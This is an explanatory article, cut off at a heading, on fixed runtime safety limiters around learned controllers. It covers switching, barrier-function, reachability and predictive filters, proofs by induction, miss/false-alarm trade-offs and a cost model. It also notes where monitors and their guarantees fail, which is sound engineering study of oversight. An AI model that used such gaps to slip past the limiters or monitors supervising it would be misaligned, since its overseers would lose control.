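# Fixed Runtime Safety Limiters around Learned Controllers

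## What a runtime safety limiter is

A runtime safety limiter is a component between whatever issues commands and the machine or software that carries them out. It lets most commands through unchanged and overrides the few that could lead to failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and manipulator arms. According to the paper, limiters are appealing partly because engineers can rarely prove that a complex controller such as a neural network is safe, but can check a simple limiter much more easily.

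Suppose a trained neural network is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away. The network issues a command ten times a second, and the latest one is for more throttle, enough to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. Before the command reaches the engine, a small program calculates where the car would be a tenth of a second later, and whether full braking (8 metres per second squared) could still stop it short of the wall. The car would be 28.0 metres away, travelling at 20.3 metres per second. Stopping from speed *v* with deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), here 25.8 metres, so the program lets the command through. When the network issues the same command again, the car would end up 25.9 metres from the wall and need 26.5 metres to stop. The program discards the throttle command and brakes instead, and the car stops about two metres from the wall.

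The network is the *operator*, the general term for the person, trained policy or software agent that issues the commands. It is also a *learned controller* because its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules an engineer wrote. The small program is the *limiter*. Its stopping-distance check is the *monitor*, and full braking is the *fallback*, the action that replaces a refused command. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit the wall. The *safe set* contains the states from which the car can still avoid failure forever, which here means every state where the distance to the wall is at least *v*²/2*a*.

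Many states lie in neither set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer stop in time. A monitor that only detected collisions would therefore always act too late. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) states the general requirement that the monitor may pass a command only if the fallback could still keep the system out of the failure set afterwards. The braking in the earlier example works because the check a tenth of a second before had already established that it would.

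A safe set is easy to find, as Hsu and colleagues point out, because a robot that never moves never collides, but it is hard to find one large enough for the robot to do its job. The fallback needs scrutiny too. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which tests a limiter around a trained cruise-control policy, reports that the limiter's emergency fallback can itself violate the safety constraint.

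Names for a limiter vary by field, and common ones include "safety filter", "shield" and "runtime assurance". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) tries to separate these terms. By its definitions, a shield rejects or replaces a command, a safety filter changes it as little as possible, and runtime assurance hands control to a trusted backup. Many authors ignore the distinction. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) adds that a "supervisor" in work on language models is often a second model that criticises the first, whereas a roboticist would expect a certified safety controller.

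### Switching, correcting and capping

The car in the example *switches*, meaning that the monitor's check either passes or fails, and if it fails, the fallback takes over completely. The Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified controller with a trusted backup, also works this way. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two more recent methods that switch. Model predictive shielding simulates the operator for one update interval and the fallback after that. The operator keeps control if the whole simulated path avoids failure and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill. Gatekeeper tries a range of later handover times and commits to the latest one that passes the same check.

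Switching is simple to build, but near the edge of the safe set, control may alternate rapidly between the operator and the fallback, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Some designs therefore latch, keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds.

A limiter can instead make the *smallest correction* that restores safety. At every step it solves a small optimisation problem, looking for the command closest to the operator's among those that meet a safety condition. The condition usually involves a barrier function *h*, a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, use this form for a simulated racing car:

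*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

Here *h* is the car's clearance from the track boundary along the best of three escape manoeuvres (braking straight, braking at full left lock, braking at full right lock). With γ at 0.08 the clearance may shrink by at most 8 percent per step, and with γ at 0.55 by at most 55 percent. Under such a rule, a car heading for a wall would first get less throttle, then none, then progressively more braking. The limiter uses the escape manoeuvres to compute *h*, and the car may never perform one. The smoother ride requires more computation and a valid *h*, and finding a valid *h* for complicated systems is still an open research problem.

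*Capping* is cruder than either. The limiter holds some quantity, such as steering torque, speed or spending, below a ceiling whatever the circumstances. For a command *u* with limits of ±1, it outputs max(−1, min(1, *u*)). comma.ai's driver-assistance system, openpilot, relies on such caps. According to the company's documentation page *Safety*, under the sideways limit, maximum actuation takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre off its path. An undated post on the company's blog, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, claims that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network, because separate firmware enforces the limits.

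A steering cap gives the driver time to take over. It doesn't account for walls, so a car that obeys every steering limit can still drift into one. The safety argument therefore depends on an attentive driver, as comma.ai itself stresses, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how close the car is to a crash.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) divides the field differently, into methods that replace unsafe actions, project them onto the nearest safe action, or mask them. The first two correspond to switching and smallest correction. Masking lets the operator choose only from verified actions, so the limiter never has to override one. This works only if the operator can restrict its choice to those actions, which a trained network can do if its designers planned for it and a human driver mostly can't.

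### What "fixed" means

A limiter is fixed if its rule stays the same while the system runs, so the same command in the same situation always produces the same result. The rule does not loosen after a long record of safe operation, and the operator cannot get an exception by giving reasons. The result still depends on the situation. For example, a stopping-distance check permits more throttle at 5 metres per second than at 20.

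Engineers can write a fixed limiter by hand, or they can train its monitor or fallback beforehand and then freeze it. Hsu and colleagues review several limiters with trained parts and caution that a trained monitor can be useful in practice but provides no guarantee by itself. One remedy they describe is to train only the fallback, treat it as untrusted, and simulate it forward at runtime before relying on it.

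Unlike fixed limiters, some adaptive limiters in the same review track how nearby people behave and narrow the range of human behaviour they must allow for. This gives the robot more room to work, but the safety guarantee is usually lost unless the designer adds assumptions about people. In the cruise-control study, "frozen" refers to the driving policy; the limiter around it adjusts its margin to recent prediction errors.

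Borquez and Fisac compare fixed and adjustable settings most directly. Their limiter moves γ between 0.08 and 0.55 according to a score of how familiar the racing network's current input looks. On a track more slippery than the limiter's model assumed, the car completed all 60 simulated laps with either setting, averaging 30.8 seconds a lap with the adjustable γ and 31.3 with γ fixed at 0.08. The gain is small, the experiment is preliminary, and the result depends on the network having low confidence where the limiter's model is wrong. If the network were confident on an icy straight, the limiter would choose too loose a setting.

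### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can go wrong in two ways.

| | The command was dangerous | The command was safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The limiter overrides it** | Correct override | False alarm |
| **The limiter lets it through** | Miss | Correct pass |

A limiter can make a *miss*, which lets the car hit the wall, or raise a *false alarm*, which brakes a car that was in no danger. How much of each is tolerable depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with the F-16's ground-collision system. Lift doors must almost never miss a person standing in the way, and a false alarm at worst means someone has to take the stairs. For the F-16 system, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would lead pilots to switch it off.

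Reducing one error usually increases the other because the *safety signal*, the monitor's measurement of how close the system is to failure, is imprecise. If the car's range finder can be wrong by up to two metres in either direction, a limiter that passes any command that appears to leave room to stop will sometimes pass one that leaves the car two metres short. Requiring two spare metres on the reading prevents those misses, but the limiter will then sometimes refuse commands that would have left almost four metres of room. Better information can reduce both errors at once. With a range finder accurate to half a metre, a half-metre margin would prevent all misses, and the limiter would never refuse a command that leaves more than one metre of real room.

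The same holds when the signal is a model's score rather than a distance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) considers a monitor that flags a language model's output whenever a safety score falls below a threshold, and notes that raising the threshold can only increase the risk of false alarms.

Designers call a limiter *conservative* if it refuses many safe commands to avoid letting unsafe ones through, and *permissive* if it refuses few safe commands. A check based on a formal proof tends to be conservative by construction. Krasowski and colleagues' check may reject safe commands but never accepts an unsafe one, provided that its model covers everything the real system can do.

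Kim and colleagues identify another source of false alarms, unrelated to sensor noise. Many limiters test whether the fallback would succeed after the command, when what matters is whether the operator would. The network heading for the wall may have been about to turn into a side street, but a limiter whose only fallback is braking will stop it anyway.

In the racing experiment, when the track had the grip that the limiter's model assumed, the car never crashed at either fixed setting, but laps took 31.4 seconds at the conservative setting and 30.4 at the permissive one. On the slippery track, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps at the permissive setting and in none at the conservative one. The conservative setting therefore prevented crashes only when the model was wrong, and a deployed limiter generally has no way to detect whether its model is wrong.

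### When is an override worth having?

A limiter can easily help a poor operator. Without one, the same racing network crashed in 45 of 60 laps even at normal grip, on tracks with sharper corners than any it had trained on, and almost any sensible override would improve on that. It is much less obvious when a simple, fixed rule does better than an operator who is already good, because a good operator gives few dangerous commands for the limiter to catch and many safe ones that it could block by mistake.

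Limiters can slow a controller down. The unprotected network averaged 23.6 seconds over the 15 laps it finished, compared with more than 30 seconds with a limiter, though this comparison favors the network because its average excludes the laps that ended in a crash. False alarms can also outweigh the benefit of catching failures. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates that, for a monitor on a trained robot policy, acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is below 1.01 percent. The monitor caught 88 percent of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25 percent.

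Few signals measure danger as directly as distance to a wall, so a designer may need a substitute. The familiarity score in the racing study could not detect a slippery road. It dropped at sharp corners because their shape was new to the network, and those corners happened to be where the lack of grip mattered. For a software agent about to delete a file, there may be no substitute as good as that.

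### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can cover every possible operator, including a malicious one, which testing cannot do. But it covers only the stated conditions, such as particular tyres, a given sensor range and winds below a certain speed. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The guarantee lapses outside them, usually without warning. Guarantees also differ in kind, and *Towards Safe World Models* argues against using the same word, "safe", for a formal result about an abstract model, a result that holds under bounded disturbances, and a good record on hardware.

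Simulation lets researchers replay the same event with and without the override. *Dual Stress* (2026) replayed 85 simulated collisions, applying full brakes from the moment the monitor's alarm went off, and 82 of them no longer happened. The study has not yet run a control with identical braking at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much the alarm's timing contributed. Small samples are also a problem. Even if the laps were independent, 60 without a crash would be compatible with a true crash rate of nearly 5 percent. A simulator also contains only the hazards that somebody put into it, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns against treating benchmark safety as assurance on the road.

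In experiments with learned safety signals, a threshold tuned on one set of runs may not work as intended on the next. In *RESCUE*, a threshold set for a nominal 5 percent false-alarm rate produced a rate above 7 percent on new runs.

Trials with people reveal behavior that models leave out, such as whether a driver fights the override or freezes. Few volunteers meet a real emergency in a trial that lasts an afternoon, so the experimenter has to stage one. Such a short trial also provides little evidence of how people drive after relying on the device for a year.

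Records from everyday use cover years and include rare events, but nobody assigned the limiters at random. Cars with a limiter may be newer or have more careful owners, and either could lower the crash rate even if the limiter had no effect. Accident investigations give far more detail about how a particular override failed or why it never acted. But investigators seldom study cases where a limiter prevented a crash, so accident reports can't show how often limiters work. Reports of incidents with software agents have the same bias, and the company that ran the agent may be the only one with the logs.

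## Proofs that a simple limiter can keep an untrusted controller safe

Most guarantees for limiters rest on a short argument by induction. Suppose the system starts in the safe set, which contains no failures. Suppose also that the monitor accepts a command only if the next state will be in the set, and that whenever it refuses one, the fallback supplies a command that keeps the system there. Then if the system is in the safe set at one step, it is still there at the next, so it never leaves the set and never fails.

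The argument does not depend on how the operator behaves, so it holds even if the operator is a saboteur who has read the limiter's source code. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the limiter gets no harder as the operator becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the operator. A company could therefore retrain its driving network every week and keep the same limiter. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the operator itself, and present the limiter as an addition to that confidence.

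Control theorists call a set *forward invariant* if the system never leaves it under a given controller, and *control invariant* if at least one achievable controller could keep the system there. The largest control-invariant set free of failures is the *viability kernel*. From a state outside it, no controller can guarantee safety forever. A limiter's own safe set is usually smaller than the kernel because it depends on the fallback. If a car's only fallback is braking, its safe set excludes every state from which the car could avoid an obstacle only by swerving.

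### The braking check with numbers

A car is again travelling at 20 metres per second, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. Full throttle accelerates it at 3 metres per second squared, but its brakes decelerate it at 6. If the limiter passes a full-throttle command, the car covers 2.02 metres during the step and ends it at 20.3 metres per second. It then needs 20.3²/(2 × 6) = 34.34 metres to stop. The command is therefore acceptable only if the wall is at least 36.4 metres away at the start of the step.

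Suppose the road may be wet, in which case the brakes achieve a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared. The limiter cannot measure grip, so it has to assume the road is wet. Stopping then takes 68.68 metres, and the threshold rises to 70.7 metres. On a dry road, the limiter will therefore refuse throttle over a 34-metre stretch where the command would have been harmless.

Ignoring the uncertainty is worse. A limiter designed for dry-road braking would accept full throttle at 36.4 metres and brake from the next step on. On a wet road, the car would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second, or more than 50 kilometres per hour.

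A limiter that allows for every disturbance within a stated bound gives a *robust* guarantee. A *probabilistic* guarantee assumes a distribution of disturbances and keeps the chance of failure below some small number. Hsu and colleagues consider the probabilistic kind appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may occasionally bump into things. They are more wary of it for cars, because the events that matter most can be rare enough to fall within the permitted failure rate. If one approach to the wall in a hundred happened on a wet road, a limiter designed for dry-road braking could fail on every wet approach and still meet a 99 percent target.

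### Simplex and Black-Box Simplex

The Simplex architecture, which goes back to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", closely fits the induction argument. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a system that keeps the safety of its high-assurance part while gaining the features of its high-performance part.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers determine the safe set before deployment by proving from which states the fallback can meet the safety requirement. These states form the *recoverable region*, and the fallback takes over whenever the operator is about to move the system out of it.

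The hard part is proving that the fallback is correct. Many papers on Simplex just assume it is, and Maderbacher and colleagues object that the whole guarantee is lost if nobody checks this assumption. An exact check may be impossible, because no algorithm can always determine which states are reachable in systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Verification tools therefore compute a set that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. The excess builds up over the calculation, so the computed recoverable region is too small and the limiter overrides some safe commands.

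Their remedy is to keep proving more states safe while the system runs. After an override, the program examines the state that the operator's command would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe from that state, it adds the state to the region, and the limiter no longer refuses the same command in the same situation. If it can't, it searches for a patch, a short series of commands that leads back into the known region. The limiter is not strictly fixed, because its region grows, but the region grows only after a proof, however long the system has run without an accident.

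A different approach is to give up on verifying the fallback beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, treat both the operator and the fallback as untrusted, and check a concrete plan at every step:

1. The operator proposes a command.
2. The fallback planner drafts a sequence that begins with this command and continues to somewhere safe.
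3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence, or, if the system is subject to disturbances, computes every state to which the sequence could lead.
4. If all those states are acceptable, and the system could safely repeat the last command forever, the monitor stores the sequence in place of the old one. Otherwise it discards the draft.
5. The limiter carries out the first command of whichever sequence is in the store.

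For the car on a dry road, a draft might be one step of throttle, 34 steps of full braking and then standing still. If the monitor rejects it, the car still has the plan from the previous step, which now begins with braking.

The safety proof uses the same induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start. After the limiter carries out its first command, the remainder is still safe from the new state, and the monitor replaces it only with a sequence that has passed the check. A bug in the operator or the fallback planner can make the system slow or useless, but it can't cause a failure. This includes an infinite loop, because the limiter stops waiting after a set time and continues with the stored sequence.

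A monitor that rejected every draft would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about what they call transparency. The operator keeps control at every step if its commands always leave a way to safety, the planner finds such a way whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. Real planners and monitors do not fully meet the last two conditions, so false alarms can occur.

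In the paper's main demonstration, neural networks steered simulated F-16s across a circle towards each other. Two aircraft collided without the limiter, but with it all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so their safe plans had to end differently from the car's. Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending in circles that do not intersect, which the aircraft can fly until a person intervenes.

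### Reachability

Reachability analysis finds how large the safe set could be with the best possible fallback, which Simplex leaves open. It gives every state a value, which is the smallest margin the system will ever have under the best possible control from then on. For a car 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the best control is full braking. On a dry road the car stops after 33.3 metres, so the value is 6.7 metres. At the same speed but 30 metres from the wall, the value is −3.3 metres, and no command can prevent the crash. The states with a value of zero or more make up the largest possible safe set.

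For less obvious systems, a computer works the values out backwards from a distant time horizon. At the horizon, the value *V* of a state *x* is simply its present margin *g*(*x*), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For each earlier step,

*V*(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*(next state) },

where *u* is the command and *d* the disturbance. The value is either the margin now or the best one that the controller can secure for later, whichever is smaller. The maximum stands for a controller choosing the best command, and the minimum inside it for a disturbance that responds in the most harmful way. The computer repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. In the car example, a disturbance that can halve the braking force would reduce the value at 40 metres from 6.7 to −26.7.

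The calculation treats safety as a game of pursuit, an idea that Hsu and colleagues trace to Rufus Isaacs at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs asked how close the pursuer gets to the evader, rather than whether it catches the evader. The answer is a number, and the strategy that maximises this closest distance also determines whether the evader escapes.

Once the values are known, the limiter accepts a command if the next state's value is at least zero under the worst allowed disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the command with the highest worst-case value. No correct limiter can be more permissive under the same model, and Hsu and colleagues prove that such a limiter does not lower the best performance that can be achieved safely.

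The drawback is that the values are hard to compute. The usual method stores a value for every point on a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs ten thousand points and one with six needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general nonlinear systems at about six continuous variables, while a standard model of a quadrotor drone has twelve.

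### Barrier functions

A control barrier function *h*, like the one that protected the racing car, gives up on finding the largest safe set and settles for one that a designer can write down. The racing car's limiter bounded how much *h* could shrink per step. In continuous time, the condition is

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

Here α is a function that increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. Far inside the safe set, α(*h*) is large and *h* can fall quickly. Near the edge, *h* can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

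For the car, a suitable function is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, *h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *b* is the braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The distance shrinks at rate *v*, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*). If α(*h*) is *kh*, where *k* is a constant that the designer chooses, the condition becomes

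*u* ≤ *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1).

With *k* at 1 per second and the car travelling at 20 metres per second, the condition permits full throttle only if the car is at least 63.3 metres from the wall. At the same speed, the car can at most coast at 53.3 metres. It must brake with at least half force at 43.3 metres and with full force at 33.3 metres, which is its stopping distance.

The limiter then finds the smallest correction by minimising (*u* − *u*_operator)² subject to the condition. With a single command, this means taking the lower of two numbers. When a machine has several motors, *u* is a list of commands, and for a large class of systems the condition is linear in all of them. The minimisation is then a quadratic program, which existing solvers handle quickly and reliably.

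The constant *k* sets how early the limiter intervenes. At 9 per second, the car keeps full throttle until about 36.7 metres, almost as late as with the switching check. Hsu and colleagues' proof requires *k* to be below one divided by the length of the control step, here 10 per second, because otherwise *h* could drop below zero before the limiter next acts.

Writing down *h* was easy for the car because its stopping distance has a formula. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a more complicated system, even when someone finds a barrier function, it usually covers only part of the largest safe set. If the value function from reachability is smooth enough, it is itself a valid barrier function. In the car example, reachability and the barrier function method give the same formula.

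### Predictive filters and shielding

At every step, a predictive safety filter searches for a plan over a limited number of future steps instead of computing the whole safe set. The plan must start with a command as close as possible to the operator's, avoid failure throughout according to the model, and end in a small *terminal set* where a simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. For the car, the terminal set can be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall.

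The filter carries out only the first command and then plans again. The induction argument still works because the rest of the old plan, extended by the terminal controller, is a valid plan at the next step, so a solution always exists. If the solver doesn't find one in time, the limiter can continue with the previous plan, much as Black-Box Simplex does.

Disturbances keep the system from following its plan exactly. Hsu and colleagues describe one method that surrounds the planned path with a tube wide enough to contain every deviation the disturbance bound permits. The filter plans as if there were no disturbance, but it enlarges the obstacles, shrinks the terminal set and reserves some control authority for corrections. These margins leave the system less room to operate.

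Model predictive shielding replaces the predictive filter's search with a simulation of one fixed fallback, such as full braking. It therefore misses alternatives that a predictive filter could find, such as braking gently while steering left. But it avoids an optimisation problem that, according to Schoellig and colleagues, is nonconvex whenever the dynamics are nonlinear, so a solver may miss the best answer or take too long to find one.

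### When the fallback's path is the wrong test

Limiters that simulate a fallback can stop an operator who would have stayed safe without the fallback, as with the car that was about to turn into a side street. In an April 2026 comparison, Kim and colleagues judge three designs by how much freedom they give the operator. They define a limiter's *filter-inactive set* as all the states in which it leaves the operator's command unchanged. Of two limiters with the same guarantee, the one with the larger set interferes less.

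Shielding is the special case of gatekeeper that tests only a single handover time, one update interval ahead. Gatekeeper tests a range of handover times that includes this one, so it accepts every state that shielding accepts, and sometimes others.

Backup CBF, the remaining design, uses a barrier function *h* equal to the smallest margin along the fallback's simulated path. It changes the operator's command just enough to satisfy the barrier condition. If it would leave the command unchanged in a given state and in all nearby states of its safe set, the operator can continue for at least a moment without leaving that set. The fallback works throughout the safe set by definition, so gatekeeper finds a valid handover time and also lets the operator continue. The proof does not cover states on the boundary of the inactive set, the set of states where Backup CBF leaves the command unchanged.

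A later handover helped in a simulated hallway. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second had to reach the far end while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through repeatedly at 3 metres per second. The fallback was to retreat into a side pocket. Shielding and Backup CBF sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached, so it never reached its goal. After the obstacle's first pass, Gatekeeper let the robot leave because it had found a later point at which the robot could retreat again.

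In a second simulation, a car drove along a clear lane. Its fallback was to cross a lane where another vehicle was moving and enter the empty lane beyond it. The car only had to keep going straight, but shielding and Backup CBF started the lane change.

| Limiter | Hallway: steps with the operator's command unchanged | Hallway: goal reached | Highway: steps with the operator's command unchanged |
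|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The figures are averages over only five trials per scenario, and both scenarios suit gatekeeper, so they illustrate the theorem but give little evidence of how often such situations arise. Gatekeeper's advantage shrinks if its horizon is too short or the handover times it considers are too far apart.

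Another drawback of gatekeeper is that, to test a handover six seconds from now, it must simulate what the operator will do until then. That is feasible for a trained policy that always responds to the same state in the same way, but hardly feasible for a human driver. If only a late handover is safe, the system also depends on the operator behaving as predicted until the handover, unless the limiter replays the predicted commands itself. The original argument needed no assumptions about the operator, and gatekeeper gives up part of that independence in exchange for fewer false alarms.

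### Several fallbacks instead of one

A limiter could also keep more than one fallback. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulate a library of fallback policies in parallel, such as braking and changing lanes to the left or right. The limiter discards every policy whose simulated path leads to a failure within the next few seconds. For each remaining policy, it works out which commands would satisfy the barrier condition, and selects the policy that allows the widest range. It then applies the permitted command closest to the operator's. The library can include the operator's own policy, so the limiter need not treat a safe course as dangerous just because the fallbacks are bad.

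The study's highway test is a harsher version of the wet-road problem. A simulated car travels at 10 metres per second towards a patch of black ice with one or two obstacles on it and a quarter of the normal grip. The limiter has no information about the reduced grip until the car reaches the ice. With braking as the only fallback, shielding and gatekeeper each failed in 78 of 100 trials, and Backup CBF failed in 62. The library limiter had no failures. All the single fallbacks were valid on the road as first modelled, but the ice broke the assumption behind their guarantee, while a different manoeuvre was still available.

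An older method that also uses several fallbacks had no failures on the ice either, but it took 494 milliseconds per step, while the new one took 6. The driving controller in the test issued a new command every 50 milliseconds, so the older method would be far too slow for a real car.

The rule for choosing among fallbacks mattered as much as having several. Kim and colleagues also tested a version of the library limiter that picked whichever fallback required the smallest immediate change to the operator's command. It failed in 34 of the 100 trials on ice. In a simulated hospital, where a robot had to get out of the way of stretchers that filled the corridor and moved faster than it could, this version succeeded in 1 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for the standard version. This may be because the smallest change was often no change until the stretchers were too close for the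 robot to reach a side room. Limiters usually aim to interfere as little as possible at each moment, but here that left the robot too little room to manoeuvre later.

The method's developers ran these tests themselves, and its advantage was sometimes small. In a test with a detailed drone model among 48 moving obstacles, the library limiter succeeded in all 100 trials, and a simpler barrier-based limiter with a single fallback succeeded in 99.

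For ordinary fallbacks, the guarantee covers only the simulated horizon, which was three seconds in the highway test, and an acceptable fallback may not exist at the next step. If none exists, the limiter applies the fallback with the best simulated margin, with no guarantee of safety. The induction argument applies only if every policy in the library is a certified backup with a valid barrier function and the road and obstacles don't change.

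Another theorem in the paper guarantees that the library contains a safe path if some manoeuvre would clear every obstacle by a metre and a path in the library always stays less than a metre from that manoeuvre. Tighter gaps therefore need a denser library. In a simulated warehouse, drones failed in 8 percent of trials with 4 directional fallbacks and in none with 64.

### What the proofs take for granted

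Every proof so far assumes that the system is already in its safe set when the limiter starts. A limiter switched on when the car is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second can only reduce the speed of impact. The other assumptions have to hold for as long as the system runs.

The proof holds only if the model is accurate or the disturbance bound covers its errors. Mehmood and colleagues consider an accurate model a modest requirement, because conventional control theory needs one too. Engineers can always widen the bound until it covers the errors. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model in which the disturbance alone determines the next state fits any history. But a limiter built on that model could never certify a command, because every command might lead to failure. A useful bound has to cover the model's errors while still letting the limiter certify some commands,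 and the proof does not show how to choose one.

Most of these proofs assume that the limiter knows the exact state. Hsu and colleagues relax this assumption for a robot exploring an unmapped building. Their limiter treats all unseen space as solid and passes a command only if the robot could still stop within space it has already seen to be free. The robot then never hits anything, provided that it knows its own position, its sensors never report an obstacle as free space, and nothing in the building moves. The last condition is essential because a person could walk into space that the robot has already marked as free. Rigorous guarantees remain an open problem for limiters that judge danger from raw camera images.

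The computation has to finish on time. A stored plan covers an occasional delay, but the monitor checked that plan only against the obstacles known at the time, which would not include a pedestrian who has stepped out since. Most of the proofs also treat time as a series of steps. A fast-moving system could pass through a thin obstacle between two steps, so the check has to cover the intervals as well.

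The fallback must behave in reality as it does in the model. Simulating it at runtime, as in Black-Box Simplex, catches a badly designed manoeuvre but not a worn brake pad, unless the model includes the wear. The simulation also misses harm that the model leaves out, such as a lorry hitting the back of a car after an emergency stop.

The failure set also omits that lorry, since it contained only states in which the car has hit the wall. The proof rules out only the failures the designers listed. The terminal set can have a similar omission. The braking check treats a stationary car as safe forever, so it would accept a stop on a level crossing with a train approaching.

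## A cost model for overriding a capable operator

A limiter that provably prevents crashes may still not be worth installing, because the operator might have avoided nearly all of those crashes anyway, and every false alarm does some harm.

A limiter can be worth having even if it is much less skilled than the operator, because it can act when the operator can't. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its ground-collision limiter rolled the wings level and pulled up. That is the only manoeuvre the limiter can perform, so it is less skilled than any conscious student pilot.

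Suppose an operator handles 98 of every 100 hazards, and the limiter alone would handle only 60. Replacing the operator with the limiter would raise accidents from 2 to 40. But a limiter that backs up the operator only has to handle the two hazards that the operator doesn't. If it catches 60 percent of those, accidents fall from 2 to 0.8. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that trained fallbacks are especially useful when it is easier to recognise the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour than the best course of action. For example, it is easier to tell that a car is about to hit a wall than to drive it across a city.

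### An illustrative model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real machine. The unit of cost is one false alarm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Hazards per hour | 0.001 |
| *m* | Share of hazards that the operator fails to avert | 0.02 |
| *k* | Share of those failures that the limiter also misses | 0.1 |
| *L* | Cost of an accident | 10,000 |
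| *f* | False alarms per hour | 0.05 |
| *c* | Cost of a false alarm | 1 |
| *w* | Accidents per hour that the limiter itself causes | 0.000001 |

The limiter pays when

*h* · *m* · (1 − *k*) · *L* > *f* · *c* + *w* · *L*.

The left side is the hourly cost of the accidents the limiter prevents, here 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.18. The right side is the cost of false alarms, 0.05, plus the cost of the accidents the limiter causes, 0.01, for a total of 0.06. The limiter is therefore worth having, but changing a single number can reverse this result.

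| Change | Benefit per hour | Cost per hour | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.06 | +0.12 |
| Better operator (*m* = 0.005) | 0.045 | 0.06 | −0.015 |
| Faulty sensor shared with the operator (*k* = 0.8) | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| More false alarms (*f* = 0.2) | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Worse accidents (*L* = 100,000) | 1.8 | 0.15 | +1.65 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the limiter becomes a net loss once the operator fails on fewer than one hazard in 150. Even with the better operator, it still prevents 4.5 accidents for each one it causes, and it is a net loss only because of false alarms. False alarms matter less as accidents become more serious. When the accident would be a catastrophe, the limiter is worth using almost whenever it prevents more accidents than it causes.

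The designers of the F-16 system ranked these terms through its requirements, which Hobbs and colleagues list in order of precedence as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. "Do no harm" concerns *w*. It means the system must not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a failed navigation unit, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

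A false alarm can cost much more than the interruption itself. On an automatic train, a miss can kill someone while a false alarm may only cause a delay, but *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found false alarms more damaging than misses to people's performance and their trust in automation. If a false alarm annoys an operator into switching the limiter off for 100 hours, that adds 100 × 0.12 = 12 to the alarm's own cost of 1 in the model.

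The model also treats *k* and *f* as independent, when a designer who lowers one usually raises the other. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a formula for a check that compares a noisy reading with a threshold:

miss probability = Φ(*a* − *s*).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *a* is the threshold that produces the permitted false-alarm rate, and *s* is how far a real hazard shifts the reading, in standard deviations of the noise. With *s* at 3, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent gives a miss rate of 9 percent. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 percent raises misses to 54 percent.

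These rates are per check, and a monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. The model's rate of 0.05 false alarms per hour is therefore one false alarm in 720,000 checks. If the noise is independent from check to check, a hazard would have to shift the reading by about six standard deviations for a single check to catch it nine times in ten.

### When the operator and the limiter fail together

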